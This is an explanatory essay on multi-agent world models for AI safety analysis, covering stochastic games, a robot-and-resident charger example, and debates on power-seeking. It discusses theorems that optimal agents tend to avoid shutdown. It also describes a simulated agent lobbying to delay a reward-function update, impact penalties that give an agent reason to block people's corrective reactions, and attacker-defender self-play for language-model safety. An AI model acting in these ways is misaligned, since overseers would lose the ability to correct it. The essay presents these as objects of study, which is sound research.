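# World models with more than one player in AI safety research

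## The question and the basic formal models

In formal work on AI safety, a world model is a mathematical description of an environment's possible states, the actions available in it, and what follows from each action. Researchers use such models to work out whether an AI system would cause harm before it is run. Most models have a single agent, usually the AI system under study, and treat the people around it and any other AI systems as part of the environment, like the weather or the layout of a building.

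Unlike the weather, people have aims and adjust their behavior when an AI system changes its own. What must a world model contain to represent two agents who want different things? In a 2020 online exchange about power-seeking AI, two researchers disagreed over how much safety work needs such models. The question has become more practical since then. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues warned that developers test AI systems in isolation although those systems will soon interact with one another. They also argued that aligning each AI agent with the party it serves does not prevent conflict if those parties' interests diverge. Representing such a conflict requires a model with more than one goal.

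### Two senses of "world model"

Today, "world model" probably more often means a predictor that an AI system learns and carries inside itself. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes world models as internal simulators that learn the structure and dynamics of an environment. It traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world in their minds, and then to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of around 1990, in which a program learns a model from experience, plans with it and acts in one loop.

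Even within this sense, researchers use the term loosely. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes the core of a world model as predicting the next state from the current state and an action. It notes, however, that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its images look, while a reinforcement learning researcher asks whether it improves performance on a task. Two papers can therefore both report strong progress on "world models" without having comparable results.

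The world model discussed here is separate from the AI system. An analyst writes it, sometimes with a machine's help, to judge the system. The proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) has three main components: a world model that describes how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model need not be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate.

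A robot with a bad learned model plans badly, whereas an analyst with a bad world model may produce a valid proof about a world that differs from the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of 1 per cent per step over 100 steps, that bound is about 37 per cent.

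The two senses can coincide. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) note that the textbook definition puts the world model inside the agent, separate from the true environment, but that a single checked program can serve as both in their software. For the question of several agents, it matters more that their "world" contains states, actions and a transition rule but no players. They treat an agent as "a user of a world, not a part of it", which is convenient for building simulators because any agent can use the same world.

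Dalrymple and colleagues expect the analyst's model to cover human behaviour in many cases. They doubt that anyone can model humans both accurately and in a form that people can inspect, so they suggest that the world model list a set of possible behaviours for each human and that the verifier check the specification against every one of them. The list does not include what the humans want.

### One player: the Markov decision process

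The standard formal model with a single player is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts:

- a set of states, S;
- a set of actions, A;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ if the player takes action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a), a number that expresses how well the player does by taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

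"Markov" describes the transition function, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the player's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of all rewards from then on, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The discount factor γ can also stand for the probability that the process continues after each step.

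The best achievable value V(s) satisfies an equation that refers back to itself:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. Every finite MDP has a policy that achieves this value from every state at once, so "optimal" has a clear meaning in an MDP. At least one such policy is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses actions at random.

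An MDP can represent a second agent only through its transitions and rewards. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called this the "solipsistic" view, in which other agents are part of the environment and their behaviour is therefore fixed.

### Several players: the stochastic game

The stochastic game, which Shapley (1953) defined in *Stochastic Games*, lifts this restriction. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman brought it to machine learning four decades after Shapley, under its other name, the Markov game.

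A stochastic game has states, transitions and a discount factor, like an MDP, but differs in two ways. First, there are n players, each with its own set of actions, who choose simultaneously. The next state depends on the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ), so the transition function becomes P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ). Second, each player i has its own reward function Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), which also depends on the joint action. A strategy profile consists of one policy for each player. Each player has its own value function, because the same events may be good for one player and bad for another.

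The older models survive as special cases. If one of two players is a dummy, with no real choice to make, the game reduces to an MDP, as *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* points out. If there is only one state and γ = 0, it becomes an ordinary one-shot game, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, note. (Both models assume that players see the state, an assumption that real agents seldom satisfy.)

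Separate reward functions also help to formalize the failures that Hammond and colleagues distinguish. They call a failure to cooperate miscoordination when the agents have the same goal and conflict when their goals differ. In a stochastic game, the reward functions Rᵢ are the same in the first case and different in the second. They use collusion to mean cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as between sellers in a market. To represent it, the model must also include the interests of the people it harms.

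"Optimal" has a less clear meaning with several players than with one, because how well a policy does now depends on the other players' policies, and often no policy is best against all of them. In rock, paper, scissors, an opponent can consistently beat any deterministic choice. Littman dealt with this by considering only games between two players with exactly opposed goals (zero-sum games) and scoring each policy against the opponent it does worst against. By that criterion, the best policy in rock, paper, scissors is to play each option with probability one third.

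Littman tested the idea on a toy version of soccer, played on a grid of four squares by five. Two learners used Q-learning, a standard method for MDPs that estimates how good each action is in each state. Two others used a variant that assumes the worst about the opponent's reply. All four won over 99 per cent of their games against an opponent that moved at random. Littman then froze each policy and trained a new challenger specifically to beat it. The two Q-learning policies won none of their games against their challengers, because Q-learning looks for deterministic policies and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. The worst-case policies won 35.0 and 37.5 per cent, though in theory they should have broken even. In this small experiment, near-perfect scores against a random opponent did not predict how badly the Q-learning policies would do against a trained challenger.

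### Best response and Nash equilibrium

Outside zero-sum games, assuming the worst about the other players is often inaccurate, because they are pursuing their own rewards and may have no interest in doing harm. Game theory uses two other notions, one of which is the best response. If every player except i follows a fixed policy, the transitions and rewards that player i faces depend only on the state and its own action, as Deng and colleagues show in their definitions. Player i therefore faces an MDP, and a best response is an optimal policy in that MDP.

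A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which every player's policy is a best response to the rest. For a stochastic game the condition reads

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every player i, every state s and every alternative policy π′ᵢ, where π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the other players. (With policies that look only at the current state, the full name is Markov perfect equilibrium.) John Nash defined the notion for one-shot games in 1950 and proved that an equilibrium always exists if players may randomise. Shapley's paper gave the corresponding proof for two-player zero-sum stochastic games, and Fink later extended it to any number of players with any mixture of goals.

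An equilibrium need not be good for the players or fair between them, and a game may have several.

### The charger example

A small example with made-up numbers illustrates all of this. A household robot and a resident share one charger, which the robot needs for its battery and the resident needs for an electric bicycle. Each morning, both decide whether to go to the charger (Go) or not (Stay) without knowing the other's choice. If only one goes, that one charges and gets a payoff of 1. If both go, they get in each other's way and each gets 0. Whoever stays gets 0.4, whatever the other does. The first number in each cell is the robot's payoff, and the second is the resident's.

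| | Resident: Go | Resident: Stay |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot: Go** | 0, 0 | 1, 0.4 |
| **Robot: Stay** | 0.4, 1 | 0.4, 0.4 |

This is a stochastic game with two players and one state. If both policies depend only on the state, today's choice has no effect on tomorrow, so studying one day is enough.

Suppose the resident goes with probability q. The robot then expects 1 − q from Go and 0.4 from Stay. Go is its best response if q is below 0.6, and Stay is if q is above 0.6. At exactly 0.6 the two are equally good and the robot may as well randomise. The payoffs are symmetric, so the same holds for the resident. That gives three equilibria:

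- the robot goes and the resident stays, with payoffs of 1 and 0.4;
- the resident goes and the robot stays, with payoffs of 0.4 and 1;
- each goes with probability 0.6, and each expects 0.4.

Only the third treats the two alike, but it works out poorly for both. They collide on 36 per cent of days and leave the charger idle on another 16 per cent. Each averages 0.4, exactly what it could get by never going.

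The charger game is related to Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses face. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) works through a version with a deterrer and an attacker, in which each side loses 1,000 in a clash and the other payoffs lie between −1 and 1. It has the same two lopsided equilibria. The calculation used for the charger gives a third here too, in which each side presses ahead with a probability of only one in a thousand. The robot and the resident risk a clash far more often because they would lose much less from it.

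The robot and the resident want different things, but neither gains from a collision. Neither a zero-sum model nor a rule of planning for the worst would capture this. A robot that assumes the worst about the resident stays home, because Stay guarantees 0.4 and Go guarantees nothing. If the resident reasons the same way, both stay home and the charger goes unused every day. This is not an equilibrium, because either of them could get 1 by going.

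The players can also fail when they share the same goal. Suppose both receive the sum of the two payoffs as a common reward, so that a day on which exactly one of them goes is worth 1.4 to both, whoever it is. They can still both go, or both stay away, if neither knows what the other will do. Hammond and colleagues class this kind of failure as miscoordination, as distinct from conflict, which the common reward removes.

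The payoff table does not determine which of the three equilibria the two players will reach, or whether they will reach one at all. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no rule for adjusting strategies over time that meets a minimal set of conditions can be relied on to lead to Nash equilibrium in every game. An analyst who assumes equilibrium behaviour is therefore making an additional claim about the players, which needs its own support.

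Adding states to a model sometimes makes a better equilibrium possible. Taking turns is the obvious solution for the robot and the resident, but they cannot do it if their policies depend only on a state that never changes. If a second state is added, so that the model records whether the date is odd or even, the robot can go on odd days and the resident on even ones. Each then averages about 0.7 a day, and neither gains by breaking the pattern.

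## Does a safety analysis need the other players in its model?

The 2020 exchange about models with several players grew out of a narrower discussion of impact measures, which are penalties that researchers add to an AI system's reward to discourage side effects and power-seeking. In July 2020, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, by Victoria Krakovna, who posts on LessWrong as Vika (2020), compared the reference states from which such a penalty can measure change. In one of her examples, a common choice of reference state gives an AI driver no incentive to stop for a pedestrian at a red light.

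Stuart Armstrong, another safety researcher, commented that the example showed a need for "semantic structure", which roughly means information about what the things in a model are. It is bad for a pedestrian to go from alive to dead, but fine for a pigeon to go from the road into the air. Krakovna disagreed. She thought a penalty for lost options would already treat the two events differently, because hitting the pedestrian eliminates more options than making the pigeon fly.

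Koen Holtman, a safety researcher, doubted that this would scale. He imagined an AI that must choose between driving over one human, several pigeons or several cats. People have particular views on how those lives compare, and he did not think anyone could reproduce those views by adjusting the constants in a formula for lost options. Krakovna clarified that some semantic structure would probably be necessary, but she wanted as little as possible and thought an AI might learn what it needed by observing the world.

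Alex Turner, who had developed one of the option-based penalties, distinguished catastrophic power-seeking from ordinary side effects such as broken vases. He thought that a clean solution to power-seeking would need no semantic structure, and that without such a solution, work on the side effects of a superhuman AI was hopeless. But he conceded that a full solution to side effects would need semantic structure for two kinds of effects. Some matter only because of what people value, as with the pigeons and cats. Others happen too far away to reduce the AI's own options, so an option-based penalty would miss a vase that the AI breaks on the other side of the planet.

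Holtman agreed that power-seeking should need less semantic structure, but he still wanted models "rich enough to capture at least 2 players being present in the environment". His argument has three premises, of which he left the last implicit:

1. Agents tend to seek power.
2. Power-seeking becomes catastrophic when at least two power-seekers with imperfectly aligned goals interact in the same environment.
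3. An analyst can study that interaction only in a model that contains both of them.

### Do agents tend to seek power?

Holtman took this premise from Turner's own work. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove theorems about which actions are optimal in an MDP for "most" reward functions. (The theorems described here come from a version revised after the exchange.) "Most" is defined by shuffling a reward function's values among the states, which produces a set of reward functions. One action beats another for most reward functions if, in every such set, it is better under at least as many functions as the other is.

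Suppose an agent must go left or right and cannot turn back. Every option on the left has a counterpart on the right, which also has some further options. If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the reward of each state on the left with that of its counterpart produces a function that makes right strictly better. Each function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so the functions that favour left can never outnumber those that favour right.

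A related theorem covers shutdown, for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. For example, an agent might be able to settle permanently in any of four states, one of them "off", with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 assigned in some order. "Off" has the highest reward in only six of the 24 possible orders, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other 18. Turner and colleagues measure power by how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible goals. States with more options also give the agent more power by this measure, for most distributions of goals.

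Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these theorems do not support a forecast of catastrophe. That forecast requires a much stronger claim than that agents seek some power. They must seek enough to permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, because they care about other things as well. An agent can also avoid shutdown without trying to take anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues support the stronger claim only with a conjecture that policies which are optimal when future rewards count almost as much as immediate ones will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

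Thorstad also considers replacing the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same theorems, most reward functions would then favour entering Dreamland. With six Dreamland states and three others, the highest reward falls in Dreamland two times out of three. If the theorems predict behaviour, designers could easily fix the danger this way. But if a sophisticated agent would see Dreamland as much the same as being off, the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

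Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, so shuffled versions of its rewards matter only if training could easily have produced them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and this preference is not a matter of luck just because there are many other crimes he could commit against her.

This doesn't refute the theorems as mathematics, but it does show that a majority of shuffled reward functions is not a probability. Converting that majority into a probability requires evidence about how training selects goals, which the MDPs in these theorems don't contain.

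*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), which responds in part to an earlier draft of Thorstad's paper, defends a more modest version of the premise. Tarsney considers an agent that maximises expected utility in a finite tree of choices and chance events. Its utilities for the final outcomes are random, with no bias towards any outcome. A position confers more power if it gives the agent a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) to choose from. If one position offers everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some small risk to get there.

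Real choices, however, usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them in a way that predicts what a random agent will choose. Take a case with four outcomes:

- option A lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely;
- option B lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each.

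An agent that finds three outcomes perfect (utility 1) and one terrible (utility 0) prefers A, because its expected utility is 1 under A and 5/6 under B. An agent that values only one outcome prefers B, because its expected utility is 1/2 under B and 1/3 under A. We therefore can't tell which option is power-seeking without knowing something about the agent's goals.

Tarsney concludes that the premise is most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and perhaps rather little in a world where many agents hold each other in check. This is in some tension with Holtman's argument, which concerns several power-seekers in one environment. If none has a real chance of dominating the others, an analyst has to look at their actual goals to know whether they will seek power, which is a reason to include those goals in the model.

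### Does the harm require two power-seekers?

A catastrophe can happen with only one power-seeker. Turner and colleagues recall a scenario from Marvin Minsky in which an agent tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis turns the planet, and everyone on it, into computing equipment. People in this scenario can be harmed just by being in the agent's way, even if they aren't competing for power.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) illustrates the same thing on a small scale. In its experiment, a robot shared a grid world with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned 1 point for every step it survived, up to 500 steps. When the two collided, their relative positions determined which one was harmed, and a harmed cat left the grid. Robots trained only for their own reward harmed the cat more often than the other robots did, and survived more easily as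 a result, because the cat was the only danger.

The charger example works similarly. Suppose the resident ignores the robot and goes to the charger on half of all days at random. The robot then earns 0.5 on average by going and 0.4 by staying away, so it goes every day. The resident gets 0 on the days they collide and 0.4 on the others, an average of 0.2. If the robot always stayed away, the resident would average 0.7, so the robot lowers the resident's average by 0.5 a day even though the resident does nothing to oppose it.

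Holtman called the interaction of power-seekers only "the main mechanism", so these cases don't refute him, but they do raise the question of what a second power-seeker adds. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza together, each so deferential that he or she would accept whatever toppings any of the others suggested. Each of them then has absolute power over the order, and nobody has any less power because the others have it too. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and are unwilling to defer. One agent's gain can then be another's loss, depending on the goals and dispositions of both. Tarsney leaves the formal conditions for future work, and Turner and colleagues likewise acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

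How much an analyst can do without a second player depends on the question. Knowing how often the resident goes to the charger is enough to predict what the robot will do. To see that the resident loses 0.5 a day, the analyst also needs the resident's payoffs. The analyst needs a model in which the resident makes choices only if the resident might respond, say by getting up earlier or unplugging the robot. Holtman's implicit premise therefore holds for contests between agents, but plenty of harm can occur without a contest.

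### Turner's minimal design and the analyst's model

Turner replied to Holtman that an AI should not need to account for other agents' power directly. His "minimal viable design" only has to keep the AI from gaining much power for itself. This approach has much in its favor, because the designers would not have to work out what people want or how much power each of them has, and errors on those points could not defeat the safeguard. Rewarding an AI for preserving or increasing human power would require it to represent the humans, whereas a weak AI can do only limited damage to anyone, whether a competitor or a bystander.

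But even the AI's own power depends partly on other people. The friends ordering pizza are powerful only because the others defer to them, and an AI could gain power in the same way if people start doing what it suggests. How much power is too much also depends on what everyone else could do to stop the AI. So a designer who leaves other people out of the AI's objective may still need to include them in the safety analysis.

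Holtman made a similar distinction in his answer. He was concerned more with how rich a model researchers need to understand power-seeking in general than with how rich a model the AI needs. Similarly, an engineer needs a model of a lift's passengers to set its load limit, even though the lift itself contains no such model. On this reading, the two men were mostly answering different questions, since Turner was describing what to build and Holtman how to study it. Turner also mentioned that he was thinking more about power-seeking among several players.

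### Safety property S2

Holtman's main example came from his own 2020 paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, which presents an agent whose goals people can change after switching it on, by uploading a new reward function at an input terminal. An ordinary reward maximiser would have reason to delay an upload that would leave it with less reward, or to manipulate people into uploading a function that gives it more.

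Holtman's design counters this with a balancing term. He splits each state into three parts: i, the reward function now in force; p, the one in force a step earlier; and x, the rest of the world, including people's mental states and the physical terminal. For a step from x to x′ the agent receives

i(x, x′) + Vₚ(i, p, x) − Vᵢ(i, p, x)

where Vₚ and Vᵢ are the best values it could expect from that state if the old or the new function stayed in force for good. Unless someone has just uploaded a new function, i and p are the same and the last two terms cancel. If an upload cuts the agent's prospects from 20 to 12, the balancing term pays it the missing 8.

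Holtman tested the design in a simulated car factory over 25 steps. The agent starts with a reward function that scores petrol cars at 2 and electric cars at 1. After its sixth action, people upload another function, which scores petrol cars at −2. In each step the agent can build ten cars of either kind, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby for a delay to the upload. Without the balancing term, the optimal policy included lobbying at every level of lobbying power above zero that he tested, and at high levels the upload never happened. With the term, the agent never lobbied.

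Safety property S2 is the claim that this agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals. To state it formally, Holtman has to compare worlds in which different parties control the terminal, whereas an MDP describes only one world. He therefore extends the model:

- He factors the transition function into one part for the next signal, I(i′ | i, p, x, a), and another for the rest of the world, X(x′ | i, p, x, a).
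- He defines two worlds, numbered k = 1 and k = 2, which have different signal parts I₁ and I₂ but the same X. In world k, the probability of moving to (i′, p′, x′) is Iₖ(i′ | i, p, x, a) · X(x′ | i, p, x, a) if p′ = i, and 0 otherwise.
- He adds a constraint, C2, under which i and p can affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. Changing them inside X makes no difference to the probability of x′.

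With π₁ and π₂ as the agent's optimal policies in the two worlds, S2 requires that

π₁(i, p, x) = π₂(i, p, x) for every state (i, p, x).

The agent does the same thing today whether the rightful owner or a thief will control the terminal from tomorrow on. Its reward function already required splitting the state into i, p and x, but not a second world or a factored transition function. Holtman introduced the latter two to define this indifference and prove that the agent has it.

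This is good evidence that an analyst may need more in a model than the agent does. It is weaker evidence that the analyst needs a second player in the model, because whoever controls the terminal appears in S2 only as a probability distribution over signals, without goals or choices. Holtman offered the case as an analogy for settings with several players.

A second version of the factory makes his point better. Here, if people find that their upload has had no effect, they attack the factory and permanently disable the equipment for petrol cars. The agent still satisfies S2, yet at lobbying powers from 0.4 to 0.8 it lobbies again. The cause is Vₚ, the value under the old reward function, which now describes an imagined future in which the agent ignores the upload, keeps building petrol cars and provokes the attack. That lowers the compensation for an upload, so the agent can gain by delaying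 it. (At 1.0 and above the lobbying disappears again.)

Holtman attributes the lobbying to the move from a single action by the people to a more repeated interaction. He exposed the weakness by giving the people one more response, without changing the agent's reward function. But the people in the simulation follow a fixed rule, so a more detailed environment was enough to reveal the problem.

### The equality metric

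Holtman took his other example from a paper that Turner had linked when asking whether an AI might need to model other agents' power. Holtman described it as a modification of deep Q-learning with an equality metric for a battery-collecting toy world, which matches the paper by Bussmann and colleagues. Their robot learns its own value for each situation and the value it would expect if it swapped places with the other agent. It acts on a weighted average of the two. With all the weight on its own value, it is an ordinary self-interested learner.

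In the battery world, a robot and a human share a grid with nine batteries. The first battery that either of them collects is worth 1 to that collector, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. To judge how fairly the two ended up sharing, the researchers calculated

Equality = 2 · min(R, H) / (R + H)

where R and H are the total rewards of the robot and the human. If the robot collects six batteries and the human three, R is 4.5, H is 2.7 and equality is 0.75. An even split scores 1. Equality was highest when the robot gave equal weight to both values. The purely self-interested robot hoarded batteries, and one that put only a quarter of the weight on itself ended up with fewer than the human.

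The empathic robot's objective does not include the equality score, which the researchers calculated from both parties' rewards for their own analysis. However, they multiplied a separate comparison robot's reward by the current equality score, so a metric that begins in the analyst's model can later become part of a design.

The human in this world moves at random, as *EMOTE* (2023), a later paper on empathic agents, also points out. The analyst's model therefore has a second reward function but no second decision-maker. Holtman considered generalizing metrics like this one, which suit a single toy world, to any world model an important research challenge. One obstacle is that the equality formula compares the robot's reward directly with the human's, which makes sense here only because the researchers assumed that the robot and the human value batteries on the same scale.

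## When another agent can be treated as part of the environment

The people in Holtman's factory follow a fixed rule, and the human in the battery world moves at random. Both examples are fixed-behaviour models, meaning one-player models whose transition probabilities include everyone else's behaviour. Such models are usually much easier to solve than games, and under one condition they give exactly the right answer for the remaining player.

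### Averaging over the other players

The condition is the one in the definition of a best response, that every other player keeps to a fixed policy. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, sets out how to build the MDP that the remaining player then faces. With one robot and one human, suppose the human takes action b in state s with probability π(b | s). The robot's transition function is then an average over what the human might do:

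P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

After the same averaging, the robot's reward function depends on the robot's action but no longer on the other player's. With several other players, each combination of their actions is weighted by the product of the individual actions' probabilities.

Suppose the charger model also recorded whether the robot's battery is full, and that going to the charger fills an empty battery only if the resident stays home. If she stays home on 30 per cent of days, the robot's chance of filling an empty battery by going to the charger is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. A loose cable that fails on 70 per cent of days would give the same probability. The robot can plan equally well in either case, but the averaged model no longer contains the resident's payoffs or any sign that she could have acted differently.

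People also react to what happened earlier. The reduction still works if the state records whatever part of the history they react to. If the other agents have a finite memory, such as a count of recent collisions, Garrido-Merchán adds that memory to the state. If the robot can't observe that memory, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, in which the robot has to infer part of the state.

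*The Definition of AI in Terms of Multi Agent Systems* (Dobrev, 2012) argues more generally that every world with several agents has an equivalent with only one. Dobrev's proof inserts the programs that compute the other agents' actions into the function that computes the next state from everybody's actions. Yet Dobrev prefers the version with several agents. In a one-agent model of tic-tac-toe, an O appears on the board each time the AI places an X, and the transition function must contain the opponent's whole method of play to determine where. If the model includes the opponent as an agent, an analyst can leave that method unspecified and assume only that the opponent is trying to win. To write down the equivalent one-agent model, the analyst must already know how the other agents behave.

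### A resident who adapts

Suppose the robot has always stayed away from the charger and the resident has gone every morning. An analyst uses a record of those mornings to build a fixed-behaviour model in which the resident goes with probability 1. In this model the robot gets 0 from Go and 0.4 from Stay, so its optimal policy is to stay away. The robot looks harmless because the resident keeps getting 1 a day.

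But suppose the resident chooses her best response to whatever the robot did the previous morning. She has gone every day only because the robot never has. If the robot starts going every day, the two collide once, and from the next morning she stays at home. The robot gets nothing on the first day and 1 a day after that, instead of 0.4 every day. With a discount factor of γ, going every day is worth γ/(1 − γ) to the robot and staying away is worth 0.4/(1 − γ), so going is better for it whenever γ is above 0.4. With γ = 0.9 the values are 9 and 4. The resident gets nothing on the day of the collision and 0.4 a day after that.

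Adding the robot's last action to the state repairs the model:

| Robot's last action | What the resident does today | Robot's payoff from Go | Robot's payoff from Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Go | 0 | 0.4 |
| Go | Stay | 1 | 0.4 |

Today's action becomes tomorrow's state. This is a correct MDP with two states, and for any γ above 0.4 its optimal policy is to go every day.

However, the analyst could not have filled in the bottom row from the record, which has no morning that follows a Go. The record would be the same for a stubborn resident who never gives way and for a patient one who gives way only after k collisions in a row. Going earns the robot nothing against the stubborn resident, but it is worthwhile against the patient one if γᵏ is above 0.4, so a robot with γ = 0.9 gains if k is at most eight. A longer record of the same kind would not help the analyst tell these residents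 apart, but a trial in which the robot goes for several mornings in a row would. Knowing the resident's payoffs would also help, because the analyst could use them to predict what she would do in situations the record doesn't cover. Even so, residents with the same payoffs might differ in how long they hold out in the hope that the robot gives up first.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) describe the general pattern in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. Once developers deploy a policy π, people, institutions and other algorithms respond to it, which changes the transition function from P in the historical data to P_π. Their "train-test-deploy gap" is the policy's expected return under P minus its expected return under P_π. They expect this gap to hurt systems that exploit regularities in the data, and call such systems self-undermining, because the other parties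 then change the behaviour the systems relied on.

Trivedi and colleagues assume in their proof, among other things, that other agents' adaptations harm the deployed system. In the charger example, the resident's adaptation helps the system. For γ = 0.9, going every day has a return of 0 under the old record and 9 once the resident has adapted, so the gap is −9. The resident, however, is worse off. Developers who watch for a drop in performance after deployment would see an improvement. This seems to me at least as worrying for safety as the case that Trivedi and colleagues emphasise.

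Trivedi and colleagues also respond to the suggestion that a model could include the adaptations. They argue that large-scale deployment creates situations without precedent, that people may react to being predicted, and that the possible combinations of responses are too many to model. The charger analyst faces the same lack of precedent. This problem is less severe for systems that developers can release in stages, because a small release yields some evidence about how people respond. Trivedi and colleagues add that even a perfect forecast would not make it legitimate for an AI system to steer people without their participation. This objection concerns how a system might use such a model, so an analyst who only wants to judge the system can accept it.

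An analyst who can't find out how the resident responds can instead check a list of possible responses, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for human behaviour in general. Planning for the worst response on the list brings back a second player. Garrido-Merchán notes that planning for the worst over a set of transition functions is the same problem as a zero-sum game against an adversary who picks the transitions, provided the adversary can choose separately for each state and action. The robot does worst against a stubborn resident, but the resident who loses most from a well-informed robot is the one who gives way quickly, so a check for harm to the resident has to include that case.

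### Impact measures and other people's reactions

The same problem arises for impact measures. Krakovna explained that the role of the baseline, the reference state for the penalty, is to filter out effects that the agent did not cause. Without that filter, the agent would have an incentive to interfere with whatever else is going on. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, express the three common baselines in terms of an MDP that includes a "do nothing" action:

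- The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began.
- The initial-inaction baseline is the state that the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise-inaction baseline is the state that would follow if the agent did nothing in place of its latest action. (Naiff and Goel call their version "future inaction".)

Stepwise comparisons usually use rollouts, which are predictions of what happens if the agent does nothing from then on, to catch delayed effects. For example, one step after an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact, so the comparison needs a rollout to include the vase breaking.

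Suppose the robot takes the charger on Monday, and the resident gives away an old sofa that day, as she had long planned. On Tuesday she fits a lock to the charger because the robot took it. The table lists which of her actions count as the robot's impact, and therefore which ones it has a reason to prevent.

| Baseline | Giving away the sofa | Fitting the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | Yes |
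| Initial inaction | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction, judged on Tuesday | No | No |

The initial-inaction baseline does not penalize the robot for the loss of the sofa, because the resident would have given it away even if the robot had never moved. It does penalize the robot for the lock, which would not exist in that case. An agent with this baseline does not interfere with what people would have done anyway, but it has a reason to stop them from reacting to it. This is a serious flaw in a safety measure, because people correct an AI system by reacting to it.

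The stepwise baseline removes this incentive once the robot has acted. By Tuesday, the resident will fit the lock even if the robot does nothing more, so the lock is part of the default. But on Monday, the rollout after Go contains a lock and the rollout after Stay does not. This difference counts against going, which is welcome if the robot then stays away. It could also favour a plan that prevents her from reacting, such as taking the charger and hiding the lock.

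The blog post *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that in Sushi, a small test environment, two option-based penalties led the agent to interfere when used with the starting-state baseline. A third penalty, based on whether the agent could still return to the baseline state, did not. The starting state could never be reached again in Sushi, so this penalty was always at its maximum and interfering could not reduce it.

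The robot's Monday calculation works only if the transition function used for the rollouts includes the resident's reactions. In the fixed-behaviour model from the earlier record, she goes to the charger every morning whatever the robot does. No rollout in that model contains a lock, so the calculation includes no penalty for provoking her.

"Doing nothing" can be a poor default. Naiff and Goel mention a self-driving car about to enter a bend, which will crash if it does nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that an agent is not penalized for side effects that would also occur under inaction. A better default for the car would be to follow the road, but such defaults are hard to define without referring to the particular task.

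### The static user in safety training

Natasha Jaques made a similar criticism of large language model training in her 2026 talk *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*. She argued that current safety training treats the user as a static environment, although users adapt and choose their best response to the model. In an earlier talk, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (2025), she described the usual procedure, in which one team attacks a fixed model and gives a dataset of successful attacks to another team to train the model on. Attacks on a fixed model tend to converge on the same few exploits, and the trained model remains vulnerable to new attacks that users devise.

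*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the work behind her argument, has a single language model play both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it, disguising a harmful request or making a harmless one look suspicious. The defender then replies. Each can reason privately before writing. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether it was a refusal. The defender is rewarded for giving harmless replies, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker gets the opposite score on each count.

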